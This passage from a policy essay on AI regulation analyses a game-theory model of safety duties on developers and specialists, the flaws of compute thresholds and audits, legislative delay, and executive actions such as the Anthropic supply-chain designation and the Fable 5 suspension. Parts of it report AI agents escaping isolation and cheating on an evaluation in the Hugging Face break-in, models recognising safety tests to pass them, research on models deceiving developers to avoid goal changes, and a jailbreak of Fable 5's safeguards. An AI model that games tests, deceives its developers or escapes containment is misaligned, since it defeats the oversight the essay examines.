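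The preprint plots this drop without giving the floor at which it begins, but the formulas can be used to calculate it. For a floor of $\theta$, the developer earns $\theta/2$ by investing nothing in safety and 0.1875 by continuing to invest, so it stops investing when $\theta$ is above 0.375. The rule therefore makes the product less safe for floors between 0.375 and 0.5, while lower floors have no effect. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses almost a quarter of its safety.

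A floor above 0.5 on the specialist makes the product safer than the default, but the developer still contributes no safety until the floor passes 0.75. Above that point, the specialist would lose money without help, so the developer must contribute again to keep the product on the market.

The headline of Yildirim's article is therefore too broad. In the study, "weak" means only a floor at or below the level the firms would have reached anyway, and even then the result depends on which firm has to meet it.

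### Rules that bind both firms

Safety floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the finished product have the opposite effect. Each firm then contributes 0.5, safety doubles to 1.0, and each firm's profit rises from 0.375 to about 0.438.

The restriction makes both firms richer because it binds them both to safety investments they would not make voluntarily. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. Suppose they promise each other to invest 0.5 each, and the developer keeps its promise. The specialist would earn 0.25 from safety by investing 0.5 too, but 0.3125 by investing only 0.25, so it breaks its promise. The developer expects this, so it does not keep its promise either.

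The following table compares several rules in the basic case. Most of the figures come from putting the floors into the paper's formulas.

| Floor on developer | Floor on finished product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
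| None | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.378 | 0.298 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A token duty on the developer is not enough. With a floor of 0.1 on the developer and 0.4 on the product, safety still falls to 0.4. But a floor of 0.25 on the developer prevents the loss completely. It only requires what the developer already does, but it stops the developer from cutting back when the specialist's duty begins.

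This matters because regulators rarely know how much safety the market would supply. An official trying to lock in present practice could easily underestimate it and require 0.4 when the true level is 0.5. If the duty falls on the specialist alone, that mistake makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues find that underestimating does no such harm when the duty falls on the developer alone, because the specialist still adds its own safety on top.

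The developer also has a financial reason to prefer duties on the specialist. A floor of 0.6 on the specialist alone raises the developer's profit by nearly a third and cuts the specialist's by about two-thirds. A large developer would therefore gain from laws on "uses, not models", even if it lobbies for them out of sincere belief.

### How general the result is

The basic case could be a fluke of round numbers, so Laufer and colleagues prove a theorem for any game with quadratic costs. In these games, a firm that puts in performance $p$ and safety $s$ pays

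$$c_{pp}\,p^2 + 2c_{ps}\,ps + c_{ss}\,s^2$$

The middle coefficient, $c_{ps}$, measures how the two kinds of work interact. If it is negative, safety work makes performance cheaper, and if it is positive, each makes the other dearer. Let $r_p$ and $r_s$ be the prices that buyers pay for a unit of performance and of safety. The theorem holds if, for both firms,

$$c_{ps} < \min\left(\sqrt{c_{pp}c_{ss}},\ \frac{c_{pp}r_s}{r_p},\ \frac{c_{ss}r_p}{r_s}\right)$$

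Under this condition, both firms choose to invest in some performance and some safety without any rule. There is then always a floor, slightly below the safety that the product would have had anyway, that backfires when the regulator applies it to the specialist alone. (The preprint's statement of the theorem puts the floor just below the developer's own contribution, but the proof works with the safety of the finished product. In the basic case, a floor just below 0.25 would do nothing.)

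A floor of 0.49 in the basic case shows why. If the developer cuts its safety by 0.02, the specialist can't let the product drop to 0.48, so it replaces half of the cut. The developer saves the cost of 0.02 but loses revenue on only 0.01. Before the cut, the last bit of safety earned the developer just what it cost, so the cut raises its profit. The condition on $c_{ps}$ is needed because the extra safety work might force the specialist to cut performance. If safety and performance interfere strongly, the developer would lose more from that than it saved.

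Sharing revenue differently can limit the harm but may not prevent it. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares, with three ways for the firms to agree on a share, and some floors backfired under all three. If the developer gets 10 percent of revenue instead of half, the formulas show that only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire, and the product loses at most 5 percent of its safety. A developer that earns a small fee from each specialist has little to gain by relying on that specialist.

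A companion theorem shows that safety floors set slightly above what each firm would have done raise both firms' profits, as long as safety and performance don't strongly help or hinder each other.

### Where the model may not fit

The result depends on buyers paying for safety. If they pay nothing, neither firm invests in safety without a rule, and a safety floor on the specialist can't make things worse. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) describes how Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, which fitted the car industry's view that safety doesn't sell. Hospitals probably pay for accurate summaries of doctors' notes, but they are much less likely to pay for a lower chance that the same model helps someone attack a power grid.

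The model therefore applies better to ordinary product safety than to catastrophic risk. No specialist was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so a duty on specialists would not have prevented it or given OpenAI a reason to be careless. Frontier developers also spend much of their safety budget on things that have little to do with specialists' sales, such as the extra computing OpenAI now uses to monitor its own models.

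A more serious objection, at least for ordinary products, is that the specialist could pay the developer to keep up its safety work. In the basic case with a floor of 0.4, the developer gains 0.0125 by withdrawing, while the specialist loses 0.1475, almost 12 times as much. A payment of 0.05 would leave both better off. The model rules this out because the firms can only divide revenue in fixed proportions. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might give different results.

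Such a contract would require the specialist to check that the developer had done the safety work. As Laufer notes, a small medical software company can't easily find the weaknesses in a model trained by OpenAI or Google. The free-riding is most plausible where specialists can't tell how safe the model they are buying is. If so, a rule that made developers disclose their test results could help without setting a minimum safety standard, since specialists could then pay for models that did well.

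Competition between developers would help for the same reason. A legal duty gives a specialist more use for a safe base model, so it might switch to a rival developer that offers one. Laufer and colleagues model only one developer and leave competition to later work. Specialists do have some choice of developer, but the cost of moving a tested medical product to another base model could make switching hard.

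Developers also sell one model to many specialists. In the paper's example, one developer supplies three specialists that face the same safety floor, and all three products become less safe. Its formulas can also be applied to a rule that covers only one field. Suppose ten otherwise identical specialists, one of them in medicine, build on one model. Without rules, the developer puts in 2.5 units of safety because it earns revenue from all ten, and each product reaches 2.75. If a regulator sets a floor of 2.7 for the medical product alone, the developer withdraws the effort that medical revenue had paid for and puts in 2.25. The medical product falls slightly, to 2.7, but the other nine fall to 2.5. Even a strict floor of 3.0, which makes the medical product safer, leaves the other nine at 2.5.

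Laufer and colleagues don't report this case, and it depends on all the assumptions behind theirs. But it suggests that someone evaluating a medical AI rule could find that medical products had improved and miss the harm, which would be in education or banking.

The model also treats safety as a single number, so a unit from the specialist fully replaces a unit from the developer. In practice, no amount of clinical checking makes up for a serious hidden flaw in the base model. If the legal test misses such flaws, the backfire could be worse than the model predicts, since the product might pass with a flaw that only the developer could have fixed. If the test detects them and the specialist can't meet the standard without the developer's work, the developer has to keep doing that work or lose the sale, which could prevent the backfire. The model also assumes that the specialist never reduces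 the safety it inherits, though Laufer and colleagues cite evidence that adapting a model can make it less safe.

Penalties in the model are strict enough that a specialist always complies or leaves the market, but real enforcement is patchier. In the basic case with a floor of 0.4, once the developer has withdrawn, complying costs the specialist 0.0225 more than ignoring the rule. If the expected fine is smaller than that, the specialist ignores the rule and adds its usual 0.25 of safety. A developer that foresees this won't withdraw, because it would be left with half the revenue from a much less safe product. So a rule that everyone knows to be unenforced doesn't backfire in this way. The worst result comes when the developer wrongly expects strict enforcement and withdraws, and the specialist then ignores the rule. Safety falls to 0.25, which is half of the default and well below the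 floor.

### Laws that resemble the model

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, regulated the use of AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) says that both developers and deployers, the organisations that use a system to make decisions, had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Because the duty covered both, the law is not the example of a misplaced duty that its focus on use might suggest.

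The resemblance depends on who counts as the developer. The law dealt with "high-risk" systems, such as a tool that screens job applicants. A company that builds such a tool on another firm's general-purpose model is what Laufer and colleagues call a specialist, even if it is a developer under the law. If the duties applied only to that company and the employers that use its tool, the firm that trained the underlying model could still have left the safety work to them.

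The Colorado AI Act never took effect, so nobody will find out how it would have worked. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with reservations, and legislators who couldn't agree on changes postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing for No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court stayed its enforcement in April 2026 during a lawsuit that involved xAI and the Justice Department. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

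Colorado's new law removes the duty of care from both developers and deployers and drops the compulsory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the old law had joint and several liability, under which an injured person can generally recover the full amount from either firm. Under the new law, each firm pays according to its own fault, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

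A developer therefore has less reason to worry about what specialists do with its system. This brings Colorado closer to the model, but the new law also moves away from it by no longer requiring specialists to run a safety programme that the developer could rely on. If developers take less care in Colorado, weaker liability would be a simpler explanation than free-riding on specialists' safety work.

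The European Union's AI Act came closer to the backfiring case in its early form. It originally covered only AI systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. As enacted, it places duties on both model developers and the firms that build on their models, as Laufer and colleagues recommend, although its definition of a "serious incident" is still written only for finished systems. In Laufer and colleagues' model, duties on both firms help only if the developer's duty is more than token. Whether the Act meets that condition depends largely on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which critics say the drafters diluted.

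California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind the large frontier developers themselves, so they don't give a developer a reason to rely on specialists. But a developer could meet the laws' publication and reporting duties while investing less in safety.

The clearest examples may be older laws written without AI in mind. A seller of medical software has to meet medical-device rules, and an employer has to obey discrimination law, whichever model they use. Where the model's developer has no matching duty, the default already has the structure that Laufer and colleagues warn about, because only the firms using the model have duties. A new duty on developers could then fix this weakness, and a government that held back for fear of making things worse would leave it in place.

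### The missing evidence

All of this is theory. Laufer says in his article that the model doesn't measure any existing law, and he and his colleagues consider it prohibitive to test each regulatory option on real firms. No one appears to have published an empirical test of the effect in AI. The theorem proves only that some floor backfires. Laufer and colleagues leave open the size of the range and of the loss in games beyond their examples.

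A good test would need a law that regulates specialists in some fields but not general-purpose developers. Researchers could then compare how developers' spending on testing and safeguards changes in those fields and in unregulated ones. This comparison would be weaker if the ten-specialist example is right, because the developer may cut safety for every field at once. Comparing developers with each other would avoid this problem, since those that earn most of their revenue from regulated specialists should cut back more than those that sell mainly to the public. However, most developers publish too little about their safety spending for either comparison.

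## Rules that measure the wrong thing or come too late

Legislators who impose safety duties on AI developers must decide which developers and models those duties cover. Most have used a compute threshold, which applies legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is $10^{25}$ operations. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, used $10^{26}$, and California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

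### Why legislators count computation

A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training it, because it has to budget for the training run, and the company that runs the data centre can check the figure. The developer can't measure how dangerous the model is at that stage. Bommasani and colleagues contrast compute with scores on safety tests, which are available only once the model exists, and with the model's effects on the public, which nobody can measure until after release.

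Compute was also a fairly good guide to capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that models had improved for several years mainly through more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Researchers could roughly forecast a model's performance from the computation and data used to train it. A compute threshold therefore covered a few rich companies that could afford the paperwork, and officials could track them through their chips and electricity use.

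The exact number, $10^{26}$ operations, has less support. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research links that figure to catastrophic risk. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

### How the threshold misfires

OpenAI released o1 in the same month as that veto. The model works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more computing time per question. A threshold based on training compute does not count this inference compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini, a much smaller version, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

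The same pattern appeared in OpenAI's main product line a year later. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less computation than GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the later stage that improves a pretrained model's reasoning and behaviour. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same overall performance.

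That is about a ninefold saving, so a model that would once have taken $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would now take about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$. It would fall well below the American threshold with no loss of ability, but remain above the European one.

The saving is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark, and it leaves out the compute OpenAI used for experiments. Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training could grow quickly while it was a small part of the total, but expanding it becomes expensive once it is as large as pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is good evidence that a better model can use less training compute, but not that compute has stopped mattering.

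A fixed threshold also covers too many models as time passes. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, if only the largest run reaches a threshold today, the largest run in two years will be 25 times that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a government with few experts would then spend those experts' time on models well behind the frontier. SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent this by adding a condition that training had cost at least $100 million.

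Even counting the operations is getting harder. Developers now use models to write training data for other models, and training runs crash and restart from a saved copy. Illinois includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its count, but its definition doesn't mention model-written training data or restarted runs. If other states count these differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

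According to Caputo, if pretraining stopped delivering gains altogether, more companies could reach the frontier by different routes, and officials could no longer keep up by watching a few well-known companies. The AI Act's threshold is formally only a presumption, because the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. But Caputo expects officials to rely on the threshold anyway, since they can't evaluate every general-purpose model.

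### Missing developers and steering them

When a law misses a model, the outcome is roughly the default. The public loses a possible benefit but is no less safe than before. A threshold makes outcomes worse than the default only if developers change their methods to stay under it and the new methods are more dangerous or harder for officials to see.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers may have a reason to do this. They also warn against replacing compute with a direct test of dangerous properties, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. The public currently relies on developers to look for these properties, so such a test could do more harm than a badly chosen compute threshold.

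Both papers argue from incentives, and neither documents a developer that shrank a training run to avoid a law. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower compute to competition and the better returns from post-training.

The incentive to stay below the threshold also depends on what the law requires above it. In Illinois, a developer above the threshold has to publish documents, report incidents and, if it is large, pay for an audit. The maximum penalty for breaking the main duties is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would be foolish to release a weaker model to avoid these requirements. But if models above the threshold needed a licence that took a year to get, a developer that expected to earn $100 million a month from a new model could gain up to $1.2 billion by staying below it. A crude threshold that does little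 harm in a disclosure law could therefore backfire in a licensing law.

Developers that avoided the threshold would probably rely more on inference compute, or on many small models working together. Both are hard to regulate in advance because the system's abilities depend on how people run it after training.

### Tests that create false assurance

A law that covers the right developer can still measure the wrong thing. If it requires a safety test, a model may recognise the test and behave better during it, or the developer may train the model to pass without making it safer. Volkswagen similarly installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

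A required test makes outcomes worse when it catches fewer flaws than the checks it replaces. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous flaw and buyers' own checks catch half of those, so five cause harm. The government then requires a test, and buyers stop checking. If the test catches eight flawed models, only two cause harm. If most flawed models can recognise the test and it catches only one, nine cause harm, almost twice as many as with no test. But if buyers keep checking, they catch about half of those nine, and even the poor test helps slightly.

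There is some evidence that models undermine tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to cheat on an evaluation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also cite early experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers disagree about whether this would happen outside the laboratory. The other half of the argument, that officials and buyers relax after a model passes, is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for frontier AI.

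In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's framework requirements, which include following its own published safety framework. A good result therefore means that the developer followed its framework, which may be weak. A hospital or a legislator could easily take the result to mean that the model is safe.

Opponents of the bill also doubted that auditors would know what to check. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports an early critic's complaint that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added requirements for auditors, but a technology trade group objected that auditors had no national standards to apply. The final law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and bars payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses its auditor, which gives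 the auditor a reason to be lenient.

### What eighteen months means

Most of SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed it. Analysts often measure AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, both from 2026, give a doubling time of about four months. If that continues, the length grows over 18 months by a factor of

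$$2^{18/4} = 2^{4.5} \approx 22.6$$

On that trend, if the best model could complete a 16-hour task when Pritzker signed the law, the best model at the first audit could complete a task of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. The state agency's first report on whether to update the law is due a year after that audit, when the best model could complete tasks about 180 times as long as at the signing.

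This is an extrapolation, and small changes in the assumed trend change the result greatly. If the doubling time is seven months, which better fits the longer record since 2019, the increase over 18 months is only sixfold. METR, which runs the best-known measurements, considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Lag matters more when a legislature writes more technical detail into a law, so a 22-fold increase in task length won't weaken every rule equally. Illinois's duty to follow a published framework can survive a large change in the technology because developers must review their frameworks every year. A rule that named a particular hacking test would probably be useless by 2028, since new models might all pass it or all fail it.

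A late rule mostly leaves the default in place for longer. It makes things worse if legislators drop an earlier remedy because they expect the rule to address the problem, or if developers rush out models before it takes effect. Once in force, it can also do harm by tying developers to an outdated method. Dickinson argues that premature laws can lock in early designs and push innovation into less regulated fields. He adds that American agencies often avoid updating their rules because the procedure is slow and legally risky, and instead issue informal guidance that is harder for the public to challenge.

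### Europe's postponement

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already had safety rules. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

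The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The argument is serious because the AI Act leaves much of the detail to those standards. Without them, careful companies would have spent money guessing what inspectors wanted, and the lack of guidance could have given careless companies an excuse for not complying. If the extra time produces usable standards and the duties then start unchanged, the delay will have corrected a badly planned rule.

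But industry helps write the standards, and if unfinished standards can justify postponing a law, companies that dislike the law have less reason to finish them. During the delay, people rejected by a biased hiring system also go without the protection legislators promised them. A second postponement or a late round of exemptions would be much better evidence that Europe had weakened a good rule, but the facts so far fit either reading.

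The postponement is also a poor guide to frontier regulation because it concerns particular uses of AI, while the duties on developers of general-purpose models follow a separate timetable. The Omnibus did add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so European legislators could still act quickly against harms they could define precisely.

### Regulating the company

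Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly propose regulating companies instead of models. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a budget.

OpenAI's recent history supports this. GPT-5's final training run in 2025 was probably smaller than its predecessor's, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A $1 billion spending trigger would have covered OpenAI in both years.

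Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new" model. Rules could require a developer to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and to report separately before a major decision. They could cover risks that don't come from one model's properties, such as poor vetting of staff or theft of a secret training method.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of company-based thresholds. They note that developers with small workforces, including China's DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly dangerous models, while a general measure of size may cover a large retailer that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would exclude the retailer but could still miss a capable developer that spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous models become cheap to build, regulating the biggest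 companies won't be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers. They are less worried that a company would split its spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one.

Illinois combines the two approaches. Its heavier duties, including audits, apply to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is an odd choice because a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model and still avoid the audits.

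### Rules that can change or expire

A legislature that keeps a compute threshold can let an agency revise it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials replace the measure as well as the number, and suggest using compute only as an easy first filter to pick models for closer examination. The AI Act comes close to this, because the Commission can consider a model's test results, size and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to risky models below the threshold. In Illinois, by contrast, the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting in 2029.

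Revising rules takes expertise that governments lack, and it gives companies another chance to lobby, with less publicity than a vote. A regulator with broad discretion has the same problems on a larger scale. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes one for Britain that would oversee the most advanced AI development by applying general principles. It could respond to a new training method without waiting for Parliament, but developers would find it harder to know in advance what the law required.

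A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, needs less expertise. It removes obsolete rules that nobody has time to repeal. But it also lets opponents end a law by blocking the renewal vote, and a developer may put off expensive safety work if it expects the duty to lapse. Both problems would be smaller if only the technical part of the law expired. For example, the $10^{26}$ figure could lapse after two years, and a spending trigger would replace it automatically if legislators did nothing.

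### Disclosure before prescription

Legislators can also require information first and postpone detailed safety standards until they have learned from it. Bommasani and colleagues favour incident reporting partly because officials don't have to predict every kind of harm. Developers already produce much of the other information for their own use, so publishing it costs them relatively little.

Reporting systems also have weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. They also recommend starting with a narrow definition of what must be reported and expanding it later, because a definition that is too broad gives officials too many trivial reports.

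The Hugging Face break-in suggests that Illinois may have started with too narrow a reporting rule. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 315 require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that deception. In the break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applied and whether the agents had deceived anyone. A state with a working reporting system might therefore not hear about one of the most informative accidents of the year.

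### Learning by regulating

Supporters of early rules can accept most of these criticisms and still want to start now. Officials learn what to ask for by reading bad reports, and auditors won't train staff for work that nobody has to buy. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* similarly points out that the 2028 start date in SB 315 gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs. Supporters can therefore see the delay as partly useful.

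The American state laws offer some support. California and New York required developers to disclose their safety practices, and Illinois added independent verification. Advocates had tried and failed to get audits into the earlier laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as part of a broader shift. But legislators also copy mistakes. SB 1047 took the $10^{26}$ threshold from Biden's order, and Illinois adopted it long after o1 had exposed its main weakness. By 2026 companies and their lawyers had organised their compliance work around it.

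Governments can also build expertise without a frontier AI statute. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and, as Ritchie and colleagues describe, held back from regulating frontier development. The institute has gained experience testing models without Britain having to set a legal threshold that might go out of date. But it depends on developers to cooperate, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to do so.

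## Executive orders, emergency powers and preemption

A government can use executive power if it doesn't want to depend on developers' cooperation or wait for a legislature. An American president can sign an order in an afternoon, and an agency can send a company a binding letter under a law that Congress passed years earlier. That speed is useful when a model may be dangerous. But executive action skips most of the steps that slow a statute down, and those steps also limit what officials can do with the statute.

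### How the legal forms compare

The table describes American practice in general terms.

| Legal form | Time to take effect | How it ends | Officials' discretion | Review by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Days | Any later president can revoke it | Wide, within existing statutes | Yes, usually once an agency acts on it |
| Directive under a national security law | Hours | The agency withdraws it | Very wide | Yes, but often deferential and after the harm |
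| Agency regulation | Months or years | Usually another round of rulemaking | Moderate | Yes, on a written record |
| Statute | Often years | Repeal, expiry or a court ruling | Whatever the text allows | Yes |
| Voluntary accord | Weeks | Any signatory can stop complying | Wide, since nobody has a legal duty | Almost none |

Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their largest training runs. A developer that expects such a duty to lapse may put off expensive compliance work, as it might under a sunset clause.

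Quick reversals can also leave later officials without a suitable tool. Biden's Commerce Department had written a rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the export control list. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Thirteen months later, the department wanted to restrict a model but had no such category, and it relied on legal backing that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls "novel and uncertain".

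Statutes, including any mistakes in them, last because repeal usually requires both houses of Congress and the president to agree, and companies that have organised their compliance around a law may prefer to keep it. Old statutes also give officials powers that their drafters never had in mind. Biden used the Defense Production Act to collect reports, and in early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using it to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

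### How discretion can backfire

Officials with broad discretion can respond to a danger nobody foresaw. They can also reward or punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety, which gives companies a reason to spend money pleasing them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces a 20 percent chance that officials will block its next model, and that a block would cost it $300 million. Spending $10 million on extra safety tests would cut that chance by a quarter, to 15 percent, saving an expected $15 million, so the tests are worth the money. But if the law sets no standard, spending $10 million on courting officials might cut the chance by half, to 10 percent. The extra tests would then cut it only from 10 to 7.5 percent, saving an expected $7.5 million for $10 million spent, so the developer would court the officials and skip the tests.

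In this example, discretion makes the blocking power useless, but the outcome is no worse than the default, because the developer would also have skipped the tests if the power did not exist. Discretion makes the outcome worse than the default if officials penalise a company for something that reduces risk, or if their approval leads buyers to trust a model that nobody has checked properly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

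The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began over restrictions that the company regarded as safety measures. The department had started using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, and negotiations broke down.

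The government then did more than change suppliers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

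Anthropic sued under two statutes in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) blocked the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, which left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond first. Mondaq reports that the department, in its own memo, based Anthropic's higher risk level on the company's dealings with the press.

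A hearing might have changed the department's assessment of the risk. Officials had argued that Anthropic could keep backdoor access to Claude once it was running on national security systems, but Lin found that it had no such access. In her view, the assessment rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled". Her ruling also covered eight other agencies that MeriTalk listed as having dropped the company's products.

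The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised. The judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, but under the statute before them, what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department may therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on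 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

Whether the designation made AI more dangerous depends partly on who should decide how armed forces use it. The Pentagon holds that a private vendor shouldn't overrule an elected government on lawful uses, and a model that refuses an instruction during an operation could get people killed. But if Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented serious abuses, the designation backfires by discouraging other developers from imposing them. It may also discourage developers from criticising the government in public, though nobody has measured either effect.

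### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to selected partners working on cyber defence as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Three days later, it disabled both versions for every customer.

A government order led to this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and a senior Commerce Department official later answered questions about it in Congress. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. It did not order a shutdown for Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

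Officials acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique revealed several software vulnerabilities and produced a working demonstration of an attack on one of them. It reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

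If Anthropic is right, the order took little away from attackers, who could use the other models, while defenders lost access to Mythos 5. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw. That would directly increase the risk the order was meant to reduce. The risk could also grow if companies now hesitate to report flaws in a partner's model because Amazon's report led to a worldwide shutdown, though this is less certain.

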